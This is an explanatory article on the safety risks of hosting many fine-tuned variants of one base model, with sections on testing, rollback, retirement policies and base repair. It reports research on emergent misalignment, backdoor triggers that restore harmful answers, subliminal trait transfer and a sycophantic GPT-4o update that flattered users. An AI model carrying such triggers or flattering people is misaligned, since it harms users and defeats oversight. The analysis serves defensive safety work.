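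### Narrow training can cause broad misbehavior

Besides weakening refusals, which matters mainly when somebody makes a dangerous request, fine-tuning can make a model misbehave when the request is harmless. Betley and colleagues reported the best-known example in 2025 and later in *Nature*. As Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, further training on insecure code can lead a safety-trained model to give harmful answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored". Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Later experiments produced it with other narrow datasets, including risky financial advice.

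Researchers counting such answers have to separate harmful replies from nonsense. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a judge model scores each answer for alignment (roughly, whether it is well-meaning and harmless) and for coherence. An answer counts as emergently misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. This rule would exclude the single letters that Llama Guard misclassified.

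Zhang and colleagues found that, in most of their experiments, broad misbehavior increased as the model learned the narrow data more thoroughly. They tried several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate to see if a model could learn the data without the wider effect, but none made a meaningful difference. They also built two datasets from answers that people had written to chemistry questions online, one with the most upvoted answers and the other with the most downvoted. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones also caused some, so a provider that screened customers' data for bad answers would not have caught both datasets.

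Even a small adapter can cause emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) notes that earlier researchers demonstrated this with a single adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, although they multiplied its effect by a large scaling factor.

The insurer's letters might include a year in which staff wrongly turned down many claims, and a variant could learn more from those letters than how to turn down claims. The harmful datasets in these experiments, though, consist almost entirely of bad answers, while most of the insurer's letters are presumably fine. The risk justifies asking the variant some questions unrelated to insurance, but not assuming that one bad year has ruined the model.

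### Why inherited flaws survive

If harmless training can disturb refusals so easily, one might hope that it would disturb flaws just as easily. Often it doesn't, and a simple case explains why. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, consider a classifier that multiplies each input x by a list of weights w and uses the total as its score. Each training step changes w only by some multiple of the example that the classifier is learning from. After fine-tuning on n examples, the weights are:

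w_new = w_base + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

Now take a pattern v that has nothing in common with any of the examples, in the sense that xᵢ · v = 0 for all of them. Multiplying both sides by v makes every term after the first disappear:

w_new · v = w_base · v

The new classifier responds to v exactly as the old one did. Patterns like v always exist when there are fewer training examples than weights. The equation doesn't hold exactly for a modern language model, which is far more complicated, but the reasoning still helps with the provider's case. If the insurer's claims letters never contain the odd phrase that triggers dangerous answers, training on them does little to change the model's response to that phrase.

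Salman and colleagues tested the idea on image models by adding a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large public image collection, and training a model on the result. They then fine-tuned that model for other tasks, using pictures without the square. When they added the square to test images, the fine-tuned models made more mistakes than models fine-tuned from a clean base. This is a backdoor, a planted behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The backdoor survived when the researchers retrained only the last layer, and it survived in weaker form when they retrained the whole network. The number of marked pictures did not clearly affect how much of the backdoor the fine-tuned models inherited.

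The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor by scattering yellow squares at random through the fine-tuning data, so that the square no longer predicted anything. This worked when fine-tuning could change every layer, but not fully when it could change only the last one. An adapter falls between these two cases because it can change many layers, but only in a limited way.

Variants also inherited natural flaws from their base models. ImageNet models associate round yellow shapes with tennis balls, and they stayed sensitive to those shapes after fine-tuning on a dataset with no tennis balls. Models trained from scratch on that dataset didn't have this sensitivity.

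A customer whose data covers the flaw is in a better position. Wang and Russakovsky (2023) found in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* that image models inherit biases from their base, but that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data can correct them, often with little loss of accuracy. The customer must know about the flaw to make such changes, so the insurer can't train against a phrase that nobody has discovered.

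### What language models inherit

*Inherited Weights* (2026) lists what a fine-tuned language model takes from its base, including most of its knowledge, its way of splitting text into tokens, its cultural defaults, memorized training data and possibly backdoors. According to Ogawa and colleagues, weakness to adversarial prompts also passes from base to variant, but not from variant to base.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, using three random seeds for each combination. Versions of the same pretrained model had more similar biases than models trained on the same instruction data, which suggests that the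 biases come mainly from pretraining. A check with Llama 2 and Mistral gave the same result.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in reward models, which score other models' answers during training. Their paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compares two reward models that the same developer trained on identical preference data. Each scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest. The difference was already present in the pretrained Gemma and Llama models.

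Some inherited habits are more stubborn than others. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked models to make 4,442 kinds of arbitrary choice, such as naming a random popular butterfly. They put each question directly 30 times and then worked it into 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Their depth score is:

π = DR × FR

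DR is how often the model gives its most common answer to the direct question, and FR is how often it gives that same answer to the everyday versions of the question. One model chose the monarch butterfly every time when asked directly and 93% of the time otherwise, so π was 0.93. It answered 42 in 73% of direct requests for a random number but only 13% of the others, so π was about 0.09. The researchers call a bias deep if DR is above 0.65 and π is above 0.40, and shallow if only DR passes its threshold.

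The open model Olmo-3-7B showed deep biases on 9.8% of the questions right after pre-training and on 12.6% after all later training, while shallow biases rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. When Vo and colleagues fine-tuned a version of the model with LoRA to make its answers more varied, deep bias fell by 4.5 percentage points and shallow bias by 10.3. A bias toward butterflies is harmless, but a dangerous habit that appears under many wordings may be similarly hard for a customer to train away by accident.

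*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) finds that the layers that contribute most to stereotyped answers are nearly the same before and after post-training in three families of small models. A correction aimed at particular layers of the base may therefore also affect the right layers of a variant.

### Correcting the base doesn't always help

If flaws pass from base to variant, corrections might too. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* with RoBERTa, an older language model. One task was to identify people's occupations from short online biographies. The fine-tuned model recognized surgeons more often when the biography used "he" than when it used "she". The researchers edited the base model to weaken its associations between pronouns and occupations, then fine-tuned it as before.

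The edit worked on the base model but hardly changed the variant, which was still 1.3 times as likely to recognize the male surgeons as the female ones. Most of the remaining bias followed patterns in the fine-tuning data. A 10% increase in the share of women within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% improvement in how well the model recognized women relative to men, while a large reduction in the base model's bias was associated with an improvement of only 0.5%. Balancing the number of men and women in the fine-tuning data didn't solve the problem, presumably because the biographies still described men and women differently.

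An earlier study, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), had a more encouraging result. The researchers reduced a model's bias by training it on one or more tasks, then fine-tuned it for new ones without further correction. According to Steed and colleagues, this helped reduce bias in the later tasks. The 2020 study corrected the model by training it to behave differently, whereas the other study edited how the base represents individual words. With either method, the customer's data can teach the variant the same bias again. If the insurer's old letters treat some groups of customers worse than others, even a perfectly fair base model won't stop the variant from learning that pattern.

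### Traits that pass between variants

Flaws can also pass from one variant to another. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they named subliminal learning. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, generates data with no visible connection to the trait, such as lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those lists picks up the preference. The effect depends on both models starting from the same or a very similar base.

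A short calculation shows why the shared base matters. Let θ₀ be the weights that both models start from, and let Δ be the change that gave the teacher its trait. For small changes, the teacher's outputs differ from the base's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how sensitive each output is to each weight. When the student takes a small training step toward the teacher's outputs, its weights change by about ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. To see whether the student is moving in the teacher's direction, multiply this change by Δ:

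Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's weights, whatever the training data is about, and it normally moves the student closer. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

Customers in one fleet all start from the same base, so subliminal learning can happen if another insurer trains its variant on letters that our insurer's variant wrote. The letters could pass on an unwanted trait even if someone read every one and found nothing wrong. If the provider later withdrew our insurer's variant, the other one would keep what it had learned. Zhang and colleagues included their human-written chemistry answers partly to make sure that subliminal learning from model-written data wasn't causing their results.

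### Three places a flaw can sit

When the provider finds a flaw in a variant, it needs to know whether the flaw is in the base weights W, in the customer's change BA, or only in the combination W + BA. If the adapter is still separate, two tests can usually show which. The provider first runs the base without the adapter. If the flaw is still there, it is in the base, though the adapter may contain it too. If the flaw disappears, the provider attaches the adapter to a slightly different version of the base. If the flaw then comes back, it is probably in the adapter; otherwise, it probably depends on the original combination. The second test is less conclusive because an adapter can work badly on a base it wasn't trained for.

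The provider's odd phrase is a flaw in the base, so a base repair, which replaces W with a corrected W′, can address it. For hosted variants with separate adapters, the provider would run W′ + BA, so every such variant would include the correction, but merged or downloaded copies would not. The repair might not hold even in the hosted variants. The provider would probably train the base to refuse requests that contain the phrase, and Qi and colleagues showed that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken this kind of training. The provider would have to test whether an older adapter weakens a newer refusal.

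Repairing the base doesn't fix a flaw in the customer's own change. If the insurer's variant has learned from old letters to turn down valid claims, BA will bring that behavior to any base it still works with. The same applies to a trait that a variant picked up from another variant's letters. Somebody has to correct the training data and retrain the adapter, or change the adapter directly. A flaw can also be in both places, as the gender bias was in Steed's experiments, and then repairing the base removes only one source.

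Combination flaws are the hardest to predict. The base refuses dangerous requests and the letters contain nothing dangerous, yet the variant answers those requests. This can happen because adding BA to W can push an internal signal past a point where the output changes completely. Emergent misalignment seems to be partly a combination flaw. Zhang and colleagues used the model's internal signals before the narrow training to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in how safely a variant answered different questions. The rest depended at least partly on the training data. Strengthening the base's refusals might fix a combination flaw in one variant and create a new one in another.

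### The cost of testing a fleet

Since a base test can't certify the variants, the obvious answer is to test them all. The suite that Han and Takahashi (2026) used in *Safety Direction Adapter* to audit public fine-tunes has 12,538 prompts. Running it on 2,000 variants means:

12,538 × 2,000 = 25,076,000 prompts

At one second per answer, that would take 290 days if requests ran one at a time, or about three days if 100 ran at once. A large provider could do this occasionally. But the suite doesn't cover the insurer's own work or most of the languages its customers speak, and the provider would have to run it again after every base repair.

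Testing a random sample is cheaper. Suppose the provider tests 300 variants and all of them pass. To find the highest failure rate p that is still compatible with this result at the usual 95% confidence level, we ask which p would give 300 passes in a row only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

With 300 of its 2,000 variants tested and passed, the provider can be fairly confident that no more than 18, or about 1%, are bad, but it doesn't know which ones. Although sampling is a good way to estimate the share of bad variants in a fleet, it is a poor way to find a few of them. If exactly one variant were bad, the provider would have to test 1,900 of the 2,000 to have a 95% chance of including it.

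A better plan is probably to give every variant a short test and save the long one for suspicious results. Testing the whole fleet with the 440 requests that Hawkins and colleagues used would take 880,000 prompts. At that length, a measured compliance rate of around 30% is accurate to within about four percentage points. An increase like Gemma's, from 30% to 65%, would be obvious, but an increase of three points would usually be indistinguishable from chance variation. Chance alone would put about 100 variants outside the four-point margin, half of them on the unsafe side, and those would have to be cleared by the longer test.

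Ordinary testing, however extensive, will not reliably find a hidden trigger. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, each with three "magic words" added to the request, and 100 examples of refusals. The resulting variant had a harmfulness rate of 4.2% on plain requests, close to the original model's 1.8%, but 63.3% when the researchers added the three words. A suite of 12,538 prompts could also miss the provider's odd phrase if none of them contains it. Once the provider discovers the phrase, however, it can write a short test for it and quickly run that test on every hosted variant.

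### Does variety protect a fleet?

The differences between variants have been a nuisance so far, but if 2,000 variants all behave a little differently, perhaps they won't all fail at once. The opposite worry is algorithmic monoculture, in which many organizations rely on the same algorithm or on systems that share components. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in a 2021 model of hiring that when all firms adopt one algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what any single firm used before. Steed and colleagues start from a similar concern, that many different systems are built on a few large, similar pretrained models.

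Shared components change the worst case more than the average. Suppose each variant has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about 20 of the 2,000 variants fail each day, and 200 failing together is practically impossible. If all the failures come from the shared base, no variant fails on about 99 days out of 100, and all 2,000 fail on the remaining day. The average is 20 failures a day in both cases, but customers can switch to a working variant only when the failures are independent.

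There is evidence that related models can have different weak spots. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 30 families of open models through 741 checkpoints and recorded which questions made each model give up its answer when a user disagreed. Models with similar average scores could be vulnerable on quite different questions. For Tülu-3 8B, a checkpoint from late in its own training removed 85% of the remaining error in predicting which questions it was vulnerable on, while a sibling trained along a different route from the same pretrained model removed only 19%.

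But those siblings separated before the developer had finished training them. The provider's customers all start from the finished model, so they also share whatever its developer added later, which can include serious flaws. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports how often a misleading hint in the prompt made models abandon an answer they knew. In one model family, the rate rose from 5.3% in the pretrained model to 57.7% after the developer's first round of fine-tuning.

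Variety therefore protects a fleet mainly against flaws that arise during the customers' own training. One insurer's bad letters don't affect a bakery's variant unless the bakery trains on the insurer's outputs. Variety protects much less against a flaw that was in the base model from the start and that no customer's data touches, which is the kind Salman's yellow square represents. Even if fine-tuning removed the odd phrase's effect from one variant in ten, the other 1,800 would still respond to it.

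A customer is safe if its own variant is sound, but an attacker who can query many hosted variants needs only one that will answer harmful requests. If each of the 2,000 variants had an independent 1% chance of having lost its refusals, the attacker would almost certainly find one that had. Against this kind of attacker, 2,000 different variants are less safe than 2,000 copies of one well-tested model.

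## Withdrawing or reverting all variants together

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update over Thursday, April 24, and Friday, and by Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation), which reduced the problem, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old model back first and that paying users were due to follow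 later on Tuesday.

This was about as easy as reverting a model gets, because everyone was using the same version, OpenAI still had the previous one, and only a few days had passed. The hard part was noticing the flaw. Results had looked good in both OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users. A few expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

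The rollback probably didn't involve fine-tuned variants. Customers who fine-tune GPT-4o start from a fixed version dated August 2024, according to *With gpt-4o being deprecated*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, so an update to ChatGPT's copy would not have changed their base. Because the two were separate, the fine-tuned versions also kept running when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. A fixed base protects variants from bad updates, but it also means they don't receive improvements.

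### What a variant needs in order to go back

ChatGPT's model had one version number that mattered. A variant has two, because its behavior depends on both the base and the adapter. Its state is therefore a pair:

(base version, adapter version)

To revert a variant, the provider has to restore a pair that ran before. That requires three things:

1. The provider can still serve the old base.
2. Somebody has kept the old adapter.
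3. The variant already had an adapter before the flaw arrived.

Suppose the odd phrase from the opening case entered the base model in early March, when an update replaced W₁ with W₂, and nobody discovered it until September. By then the fleet has 2,000 variants. Customers first trained 1,200 of them after the update, including the insurer's, whose first adapter dates from later in March. The other 800 customers already had variants on W₁. Of these, 300 never moved to W₂ and 500 trained new adapters for it, but 50 of those 500 then deleted their old adapters to tidy up.

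| Variants in September | Number | Earlier version without the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Still on W₁ | 300 | Not needed |
| Moved to W₂, old adapter kept | 450 | W₁ with the old adapter |
| Moved to W₂, old adapter deleted | 50 | None |
| First trained on W₂ | 1,200 | None |

The provider can revert 450 variants, fewer than a quarter of the fleet. Another 1,250 have no version to revert to. The insurer has two saved versions, from March and June, and both have the flaw.

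The 450 also depend on the provider keeping W₁. If it had stopped serving W₁ in the summer and deleted it, none of them could go back, even with their adapters saved. Storing a copy of W₁ on disk costs little, but keeping it ready on expensive chips for a few hundred customers costs more, so a provider has a reason to retire it.

Old adapters can disappear too. According to a reply in *How long are fine tuned models retained?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, the company has no defined retention period for fine-tuned models, and customers can delete the ones they no longer need. A customer who has just trained a better version may well think they no longer need the old one.

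Nobody can arrange the third condition afterward. How quickly the provider finds the flaw matters more here than anything it does in September. If the 1,200 new customers arrived at a steady rate, about 200 joined each month. If the provider had noticed the flaw in three days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, only about 20 variants would have had no earlier version to revert to.

If the provider put W₁ back under all 2,000 adapters, not every customer would return to an earlier version. The insurer, for example, has never run its June adapter on W₁, so that combination would be new. If the customers supplied their data, the provider could retrain the 1,200 adapters on W₁ in two days on 100 chips, at the speed that Xu and colleagues reported, but this would also produce new models rather than restore earlier ones.

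Even these 450 customers lose whatever they trained into their variants since March, and they get back any faults in W₁ that the March update had fixed. The provider also has to switch the base and adapter in each pair at the same time. If it switched the base first and the adapters an hour later, the 450 customers would spend that hour using untested combinations.

Switching adapters can be quick if the provider has stored them separately from the base model. Most of the difficulty lies in having the right files to switch to. *The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (2026) describes a system that runs a model with 35 billion weights from a solid-state drive. The system keeps one read-only base and stores the adapters as separate files, so replacing one generation of adapter with another means swapping two files.

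### How OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon retire variants

Hosting companies already withdraw all variants of a base model at once, usually because the base model is old. Their withdrawal rules show how far variants can be managed together.

OpenAI withdraws variants together with their base. It will shut down all fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" models on January 14, 2027, eight days after the last date for starting new training jobs. OpenAI announced the shutdown on October 14, 2026, three months ahead, although its stated minimum notice for generally available models is six months. When safety or compliance requires a faster shutdown, OpenAI promises only as much notice as is reasonably possible.

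OpenAI hasn't always retired variants together with their bases. In November 2023, when it announced that it would retire an early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, it exempted models that customers had fine-tuned from it. The base was shut down on September 13, 2024. A customer's list in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, gives the end date for the fine-tuned versions as October 23, 2026, more than two years later. OpenAI can evidently keep variants running after it stops offering their base, so it is choosing to end both when it retires them on the same day. A shutdown also doesn't have to mean deletion, since OpenAI tells developers that in some cases they may be able to arrange dedicated capacity and keep using a model afterward.

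An earlier shutdown shows why customers with fine-tuned models are harder to move to a new model than other customers. In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it would shut down the original GPT-3 models on January 4, 2024. Applications that called one of the four base models by name would switch to its replacement automatically. Customers with fine-tuned versions would have to train new ones on a newer base model, because no replacement already contained their training. OpenAI acknowledged that this was "challenging".

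Microsoft sells many of the same OpenAI models through its own cloud, but ends training and use of the variants on separate dates. Its June 2026 schedule lists October 14, 2026, as the retirement date for the GPT-4.1 base model. Existing customers can train new versions until at least April 14, 2027, and their variants can run until October 14, 2027, a year after the base model retires. The GPT-4o base model retires on October 1, 2026, and its variants retire on October 1, 2027.

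Microsoft introduced the extra year for GPT-4o variants in May 2025. davevoutila's *What’s new in Azure AI Foundry Fine Tuning* (2025), a post on Microsoft's blog, explained that some customers didn't have time to retrain and evaluate their models before the base model retired. The extension was automatic and free. In February 2026, davevoutila's *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026) reported that hundreds of customers used variants of these two models and gave March 31, 2027, as the variants' end date. The June schedule postponed that date by another six months.

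On March 31, 2026, Microsoft automatically moved standard deployments of two base GPT-4o versions to GPT-5.1, but when a fine-tuned model reaches its final date, requests to it return an error. Microsoft also reserves the right to an "emergency retirement" with shortened notice if a model has security or compliance problems.

When Amazon retires a base model on Bedrock, its cloud AI service, it stops new fine-tuning first and ends service later. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle*, retirement starts with a "Legacy" period for models added on or after September 7, 2026. This period lasts six months for most of these models and 45 days for the others. Once it begins, customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs on the base, but they can keep using existing variants, and deploy ones they trained earlier, until the base reaches its end-of-life date. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* describes the same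 order for models added earlier, with a Legacy period of at least six months and possibly higher prices toward the end. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, entered its Legacy period on September 30, 2026, and reaches end of life on March 30, 2027. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol is an exception and follows OpenAI's own retirement terms.

Under Amazon's rules, existing customers may lose access to a model in its Legacy period after 15 days without activity. This could affect a customer who has moved to a new base model and kept the old variant as a fallback, since a fallback normally receives no requests. The customer might have to send it an occasional request to keep it available.

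OpenAI's rule shows that a provider can withdraw every hosted variant of a base model on one date, but only on its own servers. A company with one GPT-4.1 variant at OpenAI and another at Microsoft will lose the first in January 2027 and can keep the second for nine more months. If someone found a dangerous flaw in GPT-4.1 itself, OpenAI and Microsoft would both have to act.

Under Microsoft's rule, withdrawing a base model from direct use can leave its variants unaffected. This is convenient for customers, but it would be a serious problem if the base had a flaw and a provider assumed that retiring it had dealt with the variants too.

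Amazon's order would be the most useful of the three in an emergency. If our provider had become suspicious in early June and stopped new training while it investigated, about 600 fewer customers would have been left without an alternative in September, assuming 200 new variants a month. A freeze does little harm to existing customers, so the provider can reasonably impose it before it is sure that anything is wrong.

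None of these rules reverts a variant to an earlier pair of base and adapter. When the final date arrives, the customer just gets an error message or a recommendation to use a newer base. Retirement makes reverting harder because it removes old bases. One customer in *Deprecation notice* complained about the repeated loss of "stable fallback paths". Another objected especially to losing fine-tuned models that customers had spent a disproportionate amount of time adjusting to their needs.

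A provider facing a dangerous flaw may still have good reason to withdraw all 2,000 variants at once, because it can do so in minutes without working out which ones have an earlier version. But it should recognize that this stops 2,000 customers' models, including 300 that never had the flaw, which it could leave running if it selected variants by the exact version of their base.

### Detaching the adapter as a fallback

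Adapters seem to remove the need to find a saved earlier version of a variant. If a variant misbehaves, the provider can detach its adapter and immediately return to the unchanged base model.

Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, puts this argument into formal terms. Write a model's output for input x as f(x; θ, φ), where θ stands for the base weights and φ for the adapter. Detaching changes (θ, φ) to (θ, ∅). Because θ never changed, the result is exactly the original base. If training changes θ itself and nobody keeps a copy, there is no general way to calculate what the old weights were. Konduru measures the success of a rollback with a "recoverability factor":

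RF = 1 − D(base, restored) / D(base, adapted)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two models' output probabilities differ. If the adapted model diverges from the base by 0.40 and the restored model by 0.10, RF is 0.75. An RF of 1 means the restored model behaves exactly like the base. In Konduru's experiments, detaching an adapter returned the model to the original within numerical precision, while models with changed base weights still differed from the original after a reset.

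The first result was guaranteed, because two models with identical weights give identical probabilities. The second applies only if nobody saved the original weights, because anyone with a saved copy could restore a fully fine-tuned model just as exactly. An adapter's practical advantage is that the server is already using the original base, so nobody has to remember to save it or wait for it to load.

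A more serious limitation is that RF measures how close a model is to its base, not whether the base is good. If the odd phrase is in W₂, detaching the insurer's adapter gives a perfect RF of 1, but the phrase still works as before.

*Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) reports the same thing on a smaller scale with SoLA, a system for correcting facts in a model. SoLA gives each correction its own key. When the researchers deleted a key, the model went back to its original answer and all the other corrections continued to work. A similar design might let the insurer drop its June training without losing March's. But removing a change restores whatever was there before, and in these tests that was the wrong answer that the correction had been made to fix.

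Detaching an adapter does work when the flaw is in it and the base model is sound. For example, the insurer's variant might have learned to reject valid claims because it was fine-tuned on bad letters.

A base model can need its adapter to work well, even when nobody would call the base flawed. The system in *The Other Half of the Memory Wall* compresses its base to four bits per weight and replaces part of the model with an approximation that uses fewer resources. Both steps make the model worse, and the adapter compensates. An operator who detached the adapter would get a degraded model that nobody meant to offer on its own.

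Merging an adapter into a model leaves no separate file to detach, and rounding can make it impossible to recover the whole adapter from the merged weights. Many models store each weight in BF16, a 16-bit format that can represent only certain values. If the adapter changes a weight by much less than the gap between neighboring values, the result rounds back to the old weight and the change is lost.

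*Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) measured the effect for an adapter merged into a BF16 model. In one group of matrices, the adapter's change had an overall size of 0.029, but the saved weights moved by only 0.010, about a third as much. An ordinary LoRA trained on the same data lost the same share. The loss can be much worse with four-bit weights. In *The Other Half of the Memory Wall*, 34% of the change survived merging in one matrix and 2% in another. Subtracting the base from such a merged model recovers only the part of the adapter that survived.

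Merging an adapter into its base model can change how the variant behaves. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), a study of training models to ignore misleading hints, compared merged and unmerged versions of 51 trained checkpoints on 3,406 test prompts. The researchers decided in advance to accept a merged version only if at least 99% of its answers matched the unmerged version's and three main measurements differed by no more than two percentage points. Only 3 of the 51 passed. Agreement ranged from 92.4% to 99.1%, so in the worst case about 260 answers changed. Most differences in the three measurements were small, but merging made one of the training methods noticeably less effective. The record of a known-good version should therefore show whether the adapter was merged when the variant passed its tests.

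The last difficulty is that customers may have built the rest of their system around the adapter, so removing it could do more than reduce accuracy. Microsoft's May 2025 post quotes Stuart Emslie of Discovery Bank, who says fine-tuning let the bank combine several steps into one, use a smaller model and include less background in each prompt. This is a customer testimonial, so it probably shows fine-tuning at its best. If someone removed the adapter, the bank would be sending short prompts to a small base model that had never learned the background they leave out.

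A customer can prepare for this by writing a longer prompt for the plain base, testing it, and keeping it ready. The insurer's prompt might include its house style, a summary of each policy and a few sample letters. The results would probably be worse than the variant's, but the insurer would have a tested fallback. The insurer would still need a base without the odd phrase.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its copies

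A provider cannot change or delete copies of a model that others have downloaded. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, is an example of a downloadable model that its developer later withdrew. The AI company Runway created it with funding from Stability AI, and anyone could download the weights, including from Runway's page on Hugging Face.

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a huge index of online images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion, contained links to sexually explicit images of children. David Thiel, one of the researchers, suggested that legitimate platforms could stop offering versions of the older Stable Diffusion for download (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

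Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face about eight months later, in late August 2024. The model had been the site's most popular image generator, with more than 6 million downloads in the previous month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Hugging Face told the magazine's contributors that it had not taken the model down itself. Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models and code that had not been actively maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. That explanation gave other sites no particular reason to remove their copies.

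By September 7, a community group had put the model back on Hugging Face under a nearly identical name. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page listed 3.77 million downloads for this copy in April 2025, and Hugging Face listed 2.36 million in November. The number fell, so it must count recent downloads rather than the total since the upload. If it covers about a month, like the earlier figure of 6 million, this one copy was getting more than half as many downloads as the original had by April. Many of these downloads may be automated, so they don't measure how many people used the model.

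The community copy wasn't hard to find. In July 2025, aki0327 found that Runway's page was gone and asked on Hugging Face's forum how to get the model for a fine-tuning project, in a thread titled *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*. Another user recommended the community copy, which had "the same content". Runway's removal had delayed the new variant only until someone replied.

Two other copies were still online in the summer of 2026. The uploader flishh labels one a mirror of Runway's withdrawn model in *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, and ZXC172 calls the other an archival re-upload in *Stable Diffusion v1.5*. Apple's *coreml-stable-diffusion-v1-5*, which Apple converted for its own devices, was posted long before Runway deleted the original and was still available in September 2025.

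The removal may still have reduced the model's use, because it took away the best-known source, and someone who found the old link without knowing about the copies might have chosen a newer model. But the drop in downloads is hard to interpret because the model was also becoming outdated; ZXC172's page describes it as several major generations behind.

Reverting a variant wasn't an option here, because the problem came from the base model's training. Stability AI told IEEE Spectrum that it had used filtered training data for later models. Anyone who wanted a better base therefore had to switch to a different model and retrain their variant on it.

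Hundreds of derivative models remained on Civitai, another model-sharing site. A Civitai spokesperson told IEEE Spectrum's contributors that the company didn't know what data Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been trained on and would take the model down only if there was evidence of misuse.

The effect on a derivative depended on how its maker had packaged it. Software that fetched the base from Runway's page each time stopped working when the page disappeared. muhammad-mujtaba-ai, writing in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 taken down* on the page of one such derivative, advised people to use a different source for the base. Changing the name in the code was enough to get the derivative running again. Derivatives with the base weights already merged in didn't need Runway's page, so they kept working unchanged.

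## Moving existing adapters onto a repaired base model

Withdrawing the insurer's variant takes away its training, and reverting it brings back the odd phrase, so the provider's engineers try to repair it. They train the base model until it refuses dangerous requests that contain the phrase. The simplest way to finish would be to attach all 2,000 existing adapters to the corrected base and change nothing else, which might take minutes for hosted variants with separate adapters. Whether this works depends on how the repair and the adapter combine.

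### The algebra of a base repair

Let Δᵢ be the weight change that customer i trained (the product BA from earlier), and let R be the change the engineers made to the base. Then:

old variant = W + Δᵢ

repaired base = W + R

old adapter on the repaired base = W + R + Δᵢ

The last line contains the whole repair and the whole adapter. Because the order of addition doesn't matter, the provider would get the same model by adding R to the old variant, which is the idea behind safety patches. But adding two weight changes doesn't guarantee that the model will keep the effects of both.

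Suppose the base model calculates a harmful score for any request that contains the odd phrase, and answers the request if the score is above zero. The score is 1.0 before the repair. The repair lowers it by 1.2, to −0.2, so the base now refuses. A bakery's adapter adds 0.1, which brings the score to −0.1, so the bakery's variant refuses too. The insurer's adapter adds 0.5, which brings the score to 0.3, so the insurer's variant still answers.

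Tests of the repaired base would not reveal this, because the base passes. A stronger repair, say −2.0, would make both variants refuse, but it might also make the models refuse harmless requests.

Repairing the base model can also break a variant that worked. Suppose the base model gives claims deadlines that are three days too late. The insurer's letters contain the right dates, so its adapter learns to subtract three days, and the variant gives correct deadlines. When the engineers fix the base, the old adapter still subtracts three days, so the insurer's variant now gives deadlines that are three days too early.

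Real models have many layers, which adds another difficulty. An adapter's contribution to a layer, BAx, depends on the layer's input x. If the repair changes an early layer, x changes in all the later ones, so the adapter's contributions to those layers change even though B and A stay the same.

### Attaching the old adapter unchanged

The best case for plain reuse comes from Khan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PortLLM*. They assume that the new base has the same architecture as the old one, and that an adapter trained on it would be almost the same as the existing adapter. If Δᵢ′ is the adapter the customer would have trained on the new base, the ideal variant is:

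W + R + Δᵢ′ = (W + R + Δᵢ) + (Δᵢ′ − Δᵢ)

Plain reuse keeps the first bracket and drops the second. Khan and colleagues compared the overall size of the numbers in each bracket on four tasks. They found that the second was 79 to 194 times smaller than the first and concluded that it was negligible.

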